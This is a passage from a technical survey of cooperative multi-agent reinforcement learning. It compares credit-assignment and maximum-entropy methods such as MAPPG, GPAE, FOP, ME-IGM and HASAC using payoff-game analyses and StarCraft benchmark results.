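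Selection also leaves a credit assignment problem, since an agent's bad action can be selected when its teammates act well. Suppose 27 agents each choose between one good and one bad action with equal probability, and the team earns one point per good action. In the best two of ten sampled joint actions, each agent's action is good only about 62% of the time, so the learning signal is right on average but weak.

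This critic allows a simpler way to get a separate signal. Because it satisfies IGM, each agent could draw ten actions of its own and keep the two with the highest Q_i, much as COMIX agents do when they act. In the 27-agent example, about 99% of the actions kept would be good. This would not help in the payoff game, because the utilities there rank A last.

### What the theorem and the tests support

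Wang, Deng and Ren state a theorem that the policies π_ρ from their method are at least as good as the policies π_g from the centralised gradient, for any joint history and any ρ > 0:

Σ_a π_ρ(a | τ) · Q^{π_ρ}(τ, a) ≥ Σ_a π_g(a | τ) · Q^{π_g}(τ, a).

The proof requires that, at every history, π_ρ choose actions at least as good as those of π_g, as measured by the values of π_g. Applying this inequality repeatedly then gives the result, as in standard proofs of policy improvement. But the only support for the inequality is a verbal argument that the centralised gradient can penalise a good action because of a bad teammate. This is true of individual samples, but it is little evidence about which policies the two methods eventually learn. The proof also assumes that Q_tot is correct, whereas the algorithm ranks joint actions with a monotonic estimate.

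The inequality cannot hold for every ρ > 0. A counterexample is a single agent with two actions worth 1 and 0, and an entropy bonus strong enough to keep its proposal policy near 50/50. If ρ = 0.1, nine of every ten samples are kept, and a main policy trained on them picks the better action about 56% of the time. The ordinary policy gradient would keep raising that probability towards 1.

The experiments are more encouraging. Wang, Deng and Ren compared MCEM-NCD with six other methods, including DOP, FACMAC, VDAC-mix and LICA, on nine SMAC maps from the two hardest categories. MCEM-NCD tied with the best two of these methods on 2c_vs_64zg and had the highest median win rate on the other eight maps. Its lead was clear on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, where the other methods struggled. However, Wang, Deng and Ren ran each experiment only three times and did not include QMIX.

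MCEM-NCD also earned substantially more reward than its competitors on three continuous predator-prey tasks, with three, six and nine predators. The reward functions closely resemble the one in the modified task where FACMAC's monotonic version learned nothing useful. Since MCEM-NCD's critic is monotonic too, monotonicity alone cannot explain FACMAC's failure. Stochastic policies that sample widely may find joint catches that a deterministic actor misses by following a local gradient.

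Replacing the mixing network with DOP's linear critic made little difference on easier tasks but significantly worsened results on two of the hardest StarCraft maps and with nine predators, so the nonlinear critic does help. Retrace beat tree backup throughout, and training on old episodes as well as fresh ones beat training on fresh ones alone. No experiment kept the critic and its targets and replaced only the selection step with a centralised gradient, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dealing with the mismatch.

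### Exaggerating the best joint action

MAPPG, the method that *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced at AAAI in 2023, keeps every joint action but changes its weight. It trains a monolithic critic and replaces Q(s, a) in the policy gradient with

Q_pol(s, a) = (1/β) · exp( α · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_curr)] ),

where a_curr combines each agent's currently most probable action, β here is a scaling constant, and α controls how strongly the exponential stretches differences. It spreads the values above Q(s, a_curr) far apart and squeezes those below it between 0 and 1/β. The paper calls this polarisation.

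In the original payoff game, polarisation shifts the averages in favour of A. Suppose the agents choose uniformly, the current joint action is worth 0, α = 0.1 and β = 1. The weight is e^0.8 ≈ 2.23 for (A, A), e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30 for cells where only one agent chooses A, and 1 for the rest. Agent 1 now averages 0.94 from A and 0.77 from B or C. The penalties still lower A's average, but they no longer outweigh the payoff from (A, A).

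In general, agent i's part of the best joint action has the highest polarised average if

α > −log π_others(a*_others | s) / [ Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a_second) ],

where a* is the best joint action and a_second the runner-up. The top of the fraction grows as the teammates become less likely to play their parts. For the payoff game with uniform play, the condition is α > 0.137, although any α above about 0.041 is enough.

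The proof that MAPPG's policies reach the best joint action also assumes that the agents see the full state, that the critic's values are correct and fixed, that there is a unique best joint action, and that every agent updates against its teammates' initial policies. In practice, MAPPG uses the teammates' current policies.

The condition also causes problems in large teams. If the teammates would play their parts only once in 1,000 tries, the best joint action must be weighted more than 1,000 times as heavily as the runner-up. The update then depends on rare, enormous weights, and a critic that overrates one joint action can do great damage. MAPPG therefore caps the weights and uses the more pessimistic of two critics. But with the cap, a coordinated success that is too unlikely will have too little influence on the update.

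Partial observability causes another problem, because the critic sees the state and the agents do not. Suppose action X gives a reward of 8 in one hidden state and −12 in another equally likely one, while action Y always gives 0, so Y is better by 2 on average. But with α = 0.1 and Y as the current choice, X's average weight is 1.26 and Y's is 1, so the agent learns to prefer X.

On the harder payoff game, MAPPG was the only method whose agents' most probable actions were (A, A), and this held even in the worst of its five runs. COMA estimated the value of (A, A) at 14.9, close to the true 15, but its policies never played A. However, MAPPG's agents each played A with probability only 0.4, so they earn 15 if they take their most probable actions but an average of 0.24 if they sample from their policies. COMA's agents earn 10 either way. MAPPG also achieved the best final win rates on eight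 SMAC maps, ahead of COMA, MADDPG, DOP and FACMAC.

### Dividing credit with the slope of the mixing network

Another way to get separate signals from a mixing network is to ask how much each input contributed to its output. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, do this for a single agent that chooses several actions at once, such as where to aim and whether to fire. Mathematically, this is a team whose members all see the full state. Their method, PPO-MIX, uses the critic

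Q_tot(s, a) = V(s) + f(A_1(s, a_1), …, A_n(s, a_n); s),

where A_i is the advantage of action i alone and f is a monotonic mixing network. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats f as a straight line near the sampled actions, gives action i the credit

z_i = (∂f/∂A_i) · A_i(s, a_i).

PPO-MIX divides each z_i by the sum of all the z_i and uses the resulting weights to split the team's TD error among the agents, rather than using z_i directly as an advantage. It then trains the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change them.

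If two actions have credits of +2 and −3, their total is −1 and their weights are −2 and 3. Multiplying these weights by a team TD error of −1 gives signals of +2 and −3, a distinction that VDAC's shared advantage loses. But credits that nearly cancel produce very large weights. For example, credits of +3 and −3.1 give weights of −30 and 31. In their detailed tests, Flavin and Sen use the absolute values of the credits. This makes the weights in the first example 0.4 and 0.6, so both actions receive negative signals again.

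The weights depend on the sampled actions, so they are generally correlated with the TD error. Flavin and Sen acknowledge that the usual guarantee of an unbiased gradient no longer applies. In their linear version, VDN-PPO, the weights depend only on the state, so they can change the size of an action's expected update in that state but not its direction.

A small test task shows how much the weights help. The state indicates which of two actions matters and what it should be. Getting that action right earns 1 and getting it wrong costs 1, while the other action costs 0.1 unless it is zero. Flavin and Sen trained each version 16 times:

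| Critic | How the signal is divided | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| One state value | Same for both actions | 6.7 |
| Sum | Same for both actions | 82.3 |
| Sum | Taylor weights | 85.3 |
| Mixing network | Same for both actions | 85.3 |
| Mixing network | Taylor weights | 89.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from factoring the critic, even when both actions received the same signal. The Taylor weights added three or four points. This matches the VDAC results, where a better value estimate seemed to matter more than individual credit. Based on their wider set of tasks, Flavin and Sen advise against mixing networks when there are many actions, partly because the Q-learning versions became clearly worse as the action space grew.

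### Separate advantages without factoring the critic

Agents can get separate learning signals without a factored critic. Zhao and Xie (2025) point out in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agent i's baseline can average over the actions of any group of agents that includes agent i without biasing agent i's gradient. Their method, MACA, combines COMA's baseline and the ordinary state value with a third baseline, which averages over the actions of the agents most closely related to agent i, as measured by an attention network.

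*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* instead divides the team's advantage among the agents. It estimates how well each group's actions would do if everyone else followed their current policies, then tries to give every group at least that much credit. Suppose agent 1's action has an advantage of 5 on its own, agent 2's has −5, and the two together also have −5. The method can give them credits of 2.5 and −7.5, whereas COMA would give them 0 and −10. Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing the advantage this way can change the expected gradient.

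Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, stay closer to COMA. Their method, GPAE, trains a network to predict COMA's baseline for agent i, B_i(s, a_others), directly. It therefore doesn't need accurate values for each action the agent could have taken, which Su and colleagues suspected was COMA's weakness. Each agent has its own TD error,

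δ_i = r + γ · B_i(s′, a′_others) − B_i(s, a_others),

and its advantage is δ_i plus its later TD errors, discounted by γλ at each step. With λ = 1, this equals the return minus B_i. For a single agent, the formula reduces to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard multi-step estimate in PPO.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeated updates of B_i converge and that the policy gradient is unbiased when λ = 1, assuming full observability. In the payoff game, agent 1's expected advantage for A is therefore still −0.89 under uniform play. GPAE assigns credit more precisely but, unlike polarisation or selection, does not change which action looks better on average.

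To test credit assignment, Kim and colleagues made one of three marines stop unexpectedly 5% of the time. GPAE's advantages distinguished that marine from its teammates most clearly. COMA's advantages distinguished it better than GAE's, which are the same for every agent, but COMA won far less often than GAE, so a separate signal is apparently of little use if it is inaccurate.

GPAE can also reuse old episodes. Its correction for changed policies multiplies each later TD error by

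λ · min(1, ρ_i · min(η, ρ_others)),

once for every intervening step. Here ρ_i is the ratio of agent i's current to its old action probability, and ρ_others is the same ratio for all its teammates together. The constant η, about 1.05, limits how far a rise in the teammates' ratio can hide a change in agent i's own policy. It needs some care: on 5m_vs_6m, GPAE won 93.1% of games with η = 1.1 but only 39.4% with η = 1.15.

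The main comparison is with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent version of PPO that gives every agent the same advantage. These are the average results of five runs of 10 million steps on tasks from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, and from the robot suite MABrax:

| Task | GPAE with old episodes | GPAE, fresh episodes only | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m (win rate, %) | 93.7 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
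| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (win rate, %) | 87.3 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 10m_vs_11m (win rate, %) | 98.5 | 47.5 | 36.4 |
| SMACv2, 10 units (win rate, %) | 75.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| ant-4x2 (return) | 3,574 | 1,666 | 1,379 |

With fresh episodes only, GPAE beat MAPPO on every task, usually by a modest margin. Its large gains on the hardest maps came when it also reused old episodes. Reuse depends on a good correction, and without one GPAE won only 34.5% of games on 5m_vs_6m. Kim and colleagues did not test MAPPO's shared advantage with the same reused data and a comparable correction, so it is unclear how much separate advantages contribute when both methods reuse old episodes.

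## Maximum-entropy methods that factor the joint policy

The methods described so far factor a value and train the agents' policies on the parts, whereas maximum-entropy methods start from the team's joint policy. They add a reward for randomness, which keeps the agents exploring and yields a simple formula for the optimal joint policy. mSAC, FOP, ME-IGM and HASAC differ mainly in how they turn that formula into policies for agents that act independently.

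### The entropy bonus and the best joint policy

The entropy of a policy measures its randomness:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · log π(a | s).

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. When agents choose independently, the entropy of the joint policy is the sum of the agents' entropies. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

J = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t)) ) ].

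The temperature α sets how much reward the team will give up for more randomness. At α = 0 this is the ordinary objective.

The value functions now count future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. The "soft" state value is

V_tot(s) = E_π[ Q_tot(s, a) − α · log π(a | s) ].

To find the best policy in a state for a given Q_tot, define

π*(a | s) = exp( Q_tot(s, a)/α ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all joint actions. A little algebra then gives

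E_π[ Q_tot(s, a) ] + α · H(π) = α · log Z(s) − α · KL(π ‖ π*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Z(s) does not depend on π, so the best joint policy is π*. If the agents cannot carry out π*, the best policy they can carry out is the one that minimizes this divergence.

In the payoff game, where (A, A) pays 8, a lone A costs 12 and everything else pays 0, the optimal joint policy looks like this:

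| Temperature | Probability of (A, A) | Probability of a lone A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | under 0.0001 | 7.99 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

(A, A) is the most probable joint action at every temperature, so a central controller with the right values would have no trouble here.

### mSAC: a critic that splits by construction

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used single-agent method that trains an actor towards π*. *Decomposed Soft Actor Critic Method for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to teams as mSAC. Like DOP's critic, mSAC's critic is a sum of utilities weighted by k_i(s), plus an offset b(s), but each utility takes only its own agent's history and action.

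As in DOP, this form makes the expected value of the next joint action cheap to compute. It also makes the optimal joint policy easy to divide. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

exp( Q_tot/α ) = exp( b(s)/α ) · Π_i exp( k_i(s) · Q_i(τ_i, a_i)/α ).

Each agent can learn its own factor and ignore the rest.

The critic learns from a buffer of 5,000 episodes, with the target

y = r + γ · E_π[ Q_tot⁻(s′, τ′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | τ′) ].

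As in SAC, mSAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two targets, which counteracts overestimation. The actors minimise

E[ α · log π(a | τ) − Q_tot(s, τ, a) ],

with fresh actions from their current policies.

In practice, Pu and colleagues pass each agent's entropy term through the mixing network along with its utility, which multiplies agent i's entropy by k_i(s). They describe this as an approximation, but it changes the optimal policy more than that suggests. Because k_i(s) multiplies both terms, it cancels when agent i's policy is optimised, and the best policy becomes proportional to exp(Q_i/α) instead of exp(k_i Q_i/α). Suppose k_i = 4, α = 1, and one of two actions has a utility 1 higher than the other. The optimal policy chooses the better action about 55 times as often as the other under the exact objective, but only 2.7 times as often under the approximation. Agents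 whose choices matter most to the team therefore explore more than they should.

The temperature adjusts itself during training through the loss

L(α) = α · ( H(π) − H_target ).

The entropy weight α falls when the policy's entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. For the map 3m, where each agent has nine actions, the published settings give a target of −9. The entropy of a discrete policy is never negative, so α can only fall, and the entropy bonus would gradually disappear. Negative targets make sense for continuous actions, whose entropy can be negative.

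In StarCraft, mSAC's final performance was about equal to QMIX's on 3m, 8m, 1c3s5z and 3s5z, somewhat worse on 3s_vs_5z, and clearly better on 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 and bane_vs_bane. Pu and colleagues point out that agents have many actions on the last three maps, up to 70 on 2c_vs_64zg. This plausibly explains the gap, because a QMIX agent explores by picking among all its actions at random, whereas an mSAC agent tries promising targets more often than hopeless ones.

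Their ablation is less informative about entropy. The variant without an entropy term, mCAC, was the weakest and least stable of the three versions they tested, but it also kept only the latest 32 episodes and used a different exploration scheme. As with DOP, the loss of old data may explain much of the difference.

### FOP: assuming that the optimal policy splits

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, made the split an assumption about the task. The name stands for factorizing the optimal joint policy. Their condition, Individual-Global-Optimal (IGO), says that the optimal joint policy is the product of individual optimal policies:

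π*(a | s) = π_1*(a_1 | s) · … · π_n*(a_n | s).

IGO determines the form of the critic. Let each agent's optimal policy be exp( (Q_i − V_i)/α_i ), where α_i is the agent's own temperature and V_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides of IGO gives

( Q_tot(s, a) − V_tot(s) )/α = Σ_i ( Q_i(s, a_i) − V_i(s) )/α_i,

and therefore

Q_tot(s, a) = Σ_i (α/α_i) · [ Q_i(s, a_i) − V_i(s) ] + V_tot(s).

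Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, developed a successor to FOP that shares its basic losses. The critic minimises

( Q_tot(s, a) − r − γ · [ Q_tot⁻(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | s′) ] )²,

with a′ drawn from the current policies. Agent i's actor minimises

E[ α_i · log π_i(a_i | τ_i) − Q_i(τ_i, a_i) ].

FOP therefore uses a per-agent gradient like DOP's, plus an entropy term. The proofs treat the policies as functions of the state, but in the experiments each agent acts on its own history.

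Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that FOP's individual policies converge to the global optimum, given IGO. The optimum in question is that of the entropy-regularised objective, which at high temperatures can be far from the highest reward. The reason IGO helps is that the divergence between two product policies is a sum:

KL( Π_i π_i ‖ Π_i π_i* ) = Σ_i KL( π_i ‖ π_i* ).

Each agent can reduce its own term independently, and every such step brings the joint policy closer to the optimum, so the team cannot get stuck at a suboptimal joint policy.

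Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that FOP found the global optimum in a well-known matrix game, probably the payoff game used here, and in a differential game with continuous actions. On a set of StarCraft tasks, it substantially outperformed the value-decomposition and actor-critic methods they compared it with.

FOP did less well in later tests. Wang, Ye and Lu, one of whom had worked on FOP, compared five methods on 18 StarCraft maps and counted how often each matched or beat the best baseline. Their own method did so on 16 maps, MAPPO on 9, QPLEX on 8, QMIX on 7 and FOP on 5. FOP did better on three particle tasks, where it came second twice and third once.

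### What IGO demands

Under the value structure above, Q_tot must be a sum of per-agent terms plus a term that depends only on the state. This is as restrictive as VDN with a state offset, and more restrictive than QMIX. In the second stage of the two-step game described earlier, where the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 8, a monotonic critic can represent the rewards exactly and IGM holds, but IGO does not.

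A quick test for IGO is the cross-ratio of four probabilities. If two agents choose independently, the individual probabilities cancel:

π(A, A) · π(B, B) / [ π(A, B) · π(B, A) ] = 1.

For the optimal joint policy in the payoff game, Z cancels instead, leaving

exp( [ 8 + 0 − (−12) − (−12) ]/α ) = exp( 32/α ).

This is about 8 × 10¹³ at α = 1 and 2.7 at α = 32. It is greater than 1 at every positive temperature, so the game never satisfies IGO. But in the limit as α goes to zero, the optimal policy always plays (A, A), which two agents can carry out independently by each always playing A.

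The violation matters a great deal at moderate temperatures. Under the optimal joint policy at α = 5, each agent plays A about 55% of the time, almost always when the other does too. If the agents play A equally often but independently, exactly one of them plays A about half the time, and their average reward drops from 3.8 to −3.5.

At low temperatures, a product policy can nearly match the optimal joint policy despite the violation, but agents may fail to learn it. When α = 1, always playing (A, A) has a divergence from the optimal joint policy of only 0.0013. However, because the true payoffs are not a sum of per-agent terms, the divergence no longer splits into one term per agent, and agents that each reduce it by changing their own policy can get stuck at a poor product policy.

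This limits what the convergence theorem is worth. In a one-step game that satisfies IGO, each agent's best action is the same whatever its teammates do. Relative overgeneralisation cannot occur there, and an ordinary policy gradient with exact values would already push every agent in the right direction. (IGO also excludes tasks whose optimal joint policy needs correlated actions.)

FOP's critic is more flexible than its theory assumes. Its mixing network takes the joint action as an input, so the weights on the utilities can change with that action, and the critic can fit payoffs that are not a sum of per-agent terms. But the actors still act independently, so their joint policy cannot equal exp(Q_tot/α)/Z when Q_tot is not such a sum.

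### ME-IGM: policies that disagree with their critic

In methods such as QMIX, each agent acts greedily on its utility, so IGM guarantees that the team picks the critic's best joint action. When each agent has a separately trained stochastic policy, nothing guarantees that its most probable action is the one with the highest utility. In *ME-IGM* (AAMAS 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues trained FOP on a SMACv2 scenario with five units of the Zerg race on each side and found a large gap between the critic's highest value and its value for the actions that the policies chose.

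Their remedy computes the policy directly from the utilities:

π_i(a_i | τ_i, s) ∝ exp( f_i( Q_i(τ_i, a_i), s )/α ).

The function f_i is an order-preserving transformation, a small network much like QMIX's mixing network:

f(x, s) = W_2 · σ( W_1 · x + b_1 ) + b_2.

It processes the utility x of each action separately. As in QMIX, the weights depend on the state and are non-negative, so an action with a higher utility never gets a lower probability.

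The critic can be any that satisfies IGM. Chen and colleagues use QMIX's and QPLEX's, which gives ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX. It learns from targets of the form r + γ · Q_tot⁻(s′, a′), with a′ sampled from the stochastic policies. The transformations have their own loss,

E[ ( Σ_i f_i( Q_i(τ_i, a_i), s ) − Q_tot(s, a) )² ].

Independent policies can match exp(Q_tot/α) only if Q_tot is a sum of per-agent terms, so ME-IGM uses this loss to fit a sum of transformed utilities as closely as possible to Q_tot. The critic itself does not have to be a sum.

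These stochastic policies need the state, so they are used only to collect training data. At execution, each agent takes the action with the highest Q_i. A trained ME-QMIX team therefore chooses actions the same way as a QMIX team, so any gain must come from better training data.

#### The error bound

If the agents could move to the best policy for Q_tot itself, every update would leave each action's soft value as high as before or higher. Chen and colleagues prove that with the transformed sum, the value can fall by at most

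ε ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · E[ C · √( 2 · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ) ],

where C is the largest difference, over all joint actions in the next state, between Q_tot and the transformed sum. The bound shrinks if the sum fits well or the policy changes slowly.

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and a divergence of 0.02 between the old and new policies, it allows a fall of almost 20. The training loss also reduces the average squared difference on joint actions that the team tries, whereas C is the maximum difference over all joint actions. In the payoff game with exact values, C is at least 8, because the four cells in the cross-ratio test differ from any sum by a total of at least 32.

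Chen and colleagues report that the squared difference between the transformed sum and the learned Q_tot fell by three orders of magnitude during training, and argue that ME-IGM therefore converges to the optimal value. But this difference could be zero even if the learned Q_tot were badly wrong.

#### The payoff game

That is what happened in the payoff game. After 10,000 training steps, both ME-QMIX agents played A with probability 1. Their critic had learned these values:

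| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −14 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −8 | −28 | −30 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −10 | −30 | −32 |

The four cells in the lower right should all be 0. Every row differs from the others by a constant, so this table is exactly the sum of a row term and a column term, and it passes the cross-ratio test. ME-QMIX's policies came to agree with its critic even though the critic is accurate only near (A, A), and that accuracy was enough to find the best joint action.

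FOP did the reverse. Its critic learned all nine payoffs correctly, but its agents played A with probability 0.21 and each of the other actions with probability about 0.4. Chen and colleagues correctly treat this as misalignment, but the agents have good reason to avoid A given how their teammates play. If a teammate plays A only 21% of the time, A earns −7.8 on average and B earns −2.5. This is relative overgeneralisation, which can occur without any approximation error.

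Preserving the order of the utilities cannot by itself explain why ME-QMIX succeeded, because QMIX's greedy actions also follow its utilities perfectly, and QMIX again chose a joint action worth 0 in the same test. The difference must come from how the critic's values developed. The ME-QMIX table is close to the best-fitting sum for agents that already play A nearly all the time. That sum would put the four lower-right cells at −32. The table shows where training ended but gives little evidence of how the agents got past the early stage, when A looks worse than B.

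#### SMACv2 and Overcooked

Chen and colleagues tested ME-IGM on 15 SMACv2 scenarios for 10 million steps, with three runs each. These are some of the average win rates, in per cent:

| Scenario | QMIX | FOP | HASAC | ME-QMIX | ME-QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 70.2 | 37.8 | 22.9 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| Protoss, 10 vs 10 | 69.0 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Protoss, 20 vs 20 | 69.7 | 2.0 | – | 73.9 | 38.3 |
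| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 37.9 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Terran, 10 vs 10 | 65.8 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 37.2 | 35.2 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 40.8 | 8.0 | 17.9 | 49.1 | 42.9 |

The better of the two ME-IGM versions beat every method trained without expert demonstrations or opponent modelling in 14 of the 15 scenarios. The exception was Zerg 10 vs 10, where IPPO, which trains each agent separately with PPO, won 49.4% of games. FOP's results get much worse as the team grows, while QMIX's barely change.

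The margins over QMIX are less certain than the table suggests, because Chen and colleagues took the QMIX figures from another paper. When they ran QMIX themselves for an ablation, it won 68% on Terran 5 vs 5, about ten points more than the figure in the table. The ablation, with four runs per version, gives a fairer picture:

| Scenario | QMIX | Stochastic policies, no transformation | ME-QMIX | ME-QMIX with an ordinary network as f |
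|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 68 | 73 | 74 | 58 |
| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 61 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 41 | 40 | 48 | 41 |

The standard deviations are three to five points, so only the Zerg result shows a clear benefit from adding the transformation. Replacing it with a network that can reorder the actions substantially hurt performance, which supports the claim that preserving their order matters. Giving QMIX a longer period of random exploration did not help on the Protoss map.

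The transformation in these SMACv2 experiments had only one layer. A single layer with non-negative weights can multiply each agent's utility by a state-dependent number and add a constant. The constant cancels when the policy turns these values into probabilities, so the layer's only remaining effect seems to be to give each agent a separate temperature in each state. mSAC's approximation loses this weighting. With one layer, the transformed sum has the same form as a DOP critic.

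The target entropy was also modest, at 0.24 per agent for Protoss and Zerg. An agent that takes one action 93 or 94% of the time and one other action the rest has about this entropy. Chen and colleagues found the results were not sensitive to this target.

ME-IGM was also tested on two kitchen layouts of Overcooked, a game in which cooks share the work of preparing dishes. In one layout, a cramped room, the agents get in each other's way, and in the other each agent has different advantages. In both, ME-QMIX and ME-QPLEX learned faster than QMIX and QPLEX, with higher returns early in the 10 million training steps. ME-IGM works only with discrete actions.

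### HASAC: updating the agents in turn

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) drop IGO in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICLR 2024. Their method, HASAC, uses a single, unfactored soft critic, so it gives up value decomposition. It keeps the product policy and still aims to bring that policy close to exp(Q_tot/α).

In each round, HASAC puts the agents in a random order and updates them one at a time. An agent's new policy is

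π_i(a_i | s) ∝ exp( E[ Q_tot(s, a) ]/α ),

where the average is over the new policies of agents that have already had their turn and the old policies of those still waiting. Each agent therefore responds to what its teammates have just become. With large or continuous action spaces, the actors take gradient steps towards this policy, and for discrete actions HASAC uses Gumbel-Softmax, as FACMAC does.

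Liu and colleagues prove that the entropy-regularised objective never falls from one round to the next and that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium. This idea comes from the game theorists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the reward by changing its own policy alone. In this version of a quantal response equilibrium, no agent can raise the reward plus the entropy bonus that way, and each agent's policy satisfies

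π_i(a_i | s) ∝ exp( M_i(s, a_i)/α ),

where M_i is again Q_tot averaged over the teammates' policies. HASAC's guarantee needs no assumption about the form of Q_tot, but it is also weaker than FOP's, because a game can have several such equilibria.

When DOP's linear critic is fitted to data from the current policies, it gives the actors these same averages up to a constant. An exact version of mSAC that used such data and no entropy approximation would therefore have the same equilibria as HASAC, even though mSAC's critic is much weaker.

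#### Which equilibrium?

The payoff game shows how weak the guarantee is. At α = 1, the game has one equilibrium in which both agents nearly always play A and another, worth nothing, in which they almost never do. Suppose both agents start with uniform play and know the exact payoffs. The agent that goes first lowers its probability of A from 0.33 to 0.12, and the other then lowers its own to about 0.0001, which leads them to the worthless equilibrium.

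Other temperatures do not help. As long as the teammate plays A with probability 1/3 or less, A has a lower average payoff than B, so the response gives A a probability below 1/3 at any temperature. The next agent then faces the same situation. Starting with a high temperature and gradually lowering it leads to the same outcome.

This example also contradicts the paper's stronger claim that one round of updates finds the product policy closest to exp(Q_tot/α). After the round above, the objective is about 0.27, while always playing (A, A) would give 8. The proof that the objective never falls does not depend on this claim, because each agent's step holds the other agents' policies fixed and cannot lower the objective.

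Liu and colleagues use a different game, where entropy can help. Two agents earn 5 for (A, A), 10 for (B, B) and 20 for (C, C), and lose 20 if their choices differ. Both start out playing A with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.2 each. MAPPO settles on (A, A), and so does HAPPO, a version of PPO that updates the agents in turn. HASAC's result depends on the temperature. The average rewards below follow from its reported joint policies:

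| Temperature | Most probable joint action | Its probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A, A) | 1.00 | 5 |
| 5 | (C, C) | 1.00 | 20 |
| 10 | (C, C) | 0.91 | 16.5 |
| 15 | (C, C) | 0.56 | 3.0 |

At temperature 15 the agents favour the right joint action but miscoordinate so often that they earn less than they would at (A, A).

The result at temperature 5 is surprising because updates with exact payoffs lead to (A, A). The first agent's probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.71, and the second agent's rises to 0.85. At temperature 10, the same calculation leads to (C, C). One possible explanation for the experimental result is that the entropy bonus evened out the starting policies before the critic learned the payoffs, since an untrained critic rates all actions about equally. Exact updates at temperature 5 do reach (C, C) from uniform policies.

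Entropy pulls every agent towards uniform play, so it helps when each agent's part of the best joint action also scores well on average against a teammate who acts at random. This holds in the game of Liu and colleagues, where C averages −6.7 against such a teammate, B −10 and A −11.7, but not in the payoff game. FOP gives A a probability of 0.21 in the payoff game, which matches the equilibrium at a temperature of about 8.4. The match may be a coincidence, since FOP's actors learn from utilities and not directly from the average payoffs.

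#### Results on larger tasks

Liu and colleagues report that HASAC did best on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks, which include StarCraft, Multi-Agent MuJoCo, simulated football and two-handed robot manipulation. On a robot ant with four agents, it earned more and varied less between runs than a version with deterministic policies and fixed noise. Since both versions can reuse old data, this is better evidence for learned randomness than the mSAC ablation. These are some of the median win rates on SMAC, in per cent:

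| Map | HASAC | MAPPO | QMIX | FOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.0 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 46.9 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 12.5 |
| MMM2 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.5 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| corridor | 90.0 | 97.5 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 95.0 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

IGO, which Liu and colleagues blame for FOP winning no games on three maps, cannot be the whole explanation. QMIX's agents also act independently, on utilities that a constrained critic provides, yet QMIX won more than 80% of games on two of those maps. HASAC's own policies are product policies too. FOP's problem may have more to do with how its actors and its flexible critic learn together than with what a product policy can represent.

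HASAC's lead over FOP did not carry over to SMACv2. Chen and colleagues found that with five units a side, FOP beat HASAC by 6 to 19 points for all three races, but HASAC was ahead with ten. QMIX beat both throughout. Chen and colleagues ran HASAC and FOP with the settings their designers chose for the original SMAC, so part of the drop may come from tuning.

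## What independently acting policies cannot coordinate

Two different limits can keep a team from coordinating. A critic may be unable to represent how the payoff depends on the joint action, and a product policy cannot make one agent's choice depend on another's. The payoff game from earlier shows only the critic's limit, because independent agents can play its single best joint action. A game with two equally good joint actions shows both limits:

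| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 1 | 0 |

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. It has the same payoffs as the junction where exactly one of two vehicles should pass, so if the agents independently play action 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is again

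J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

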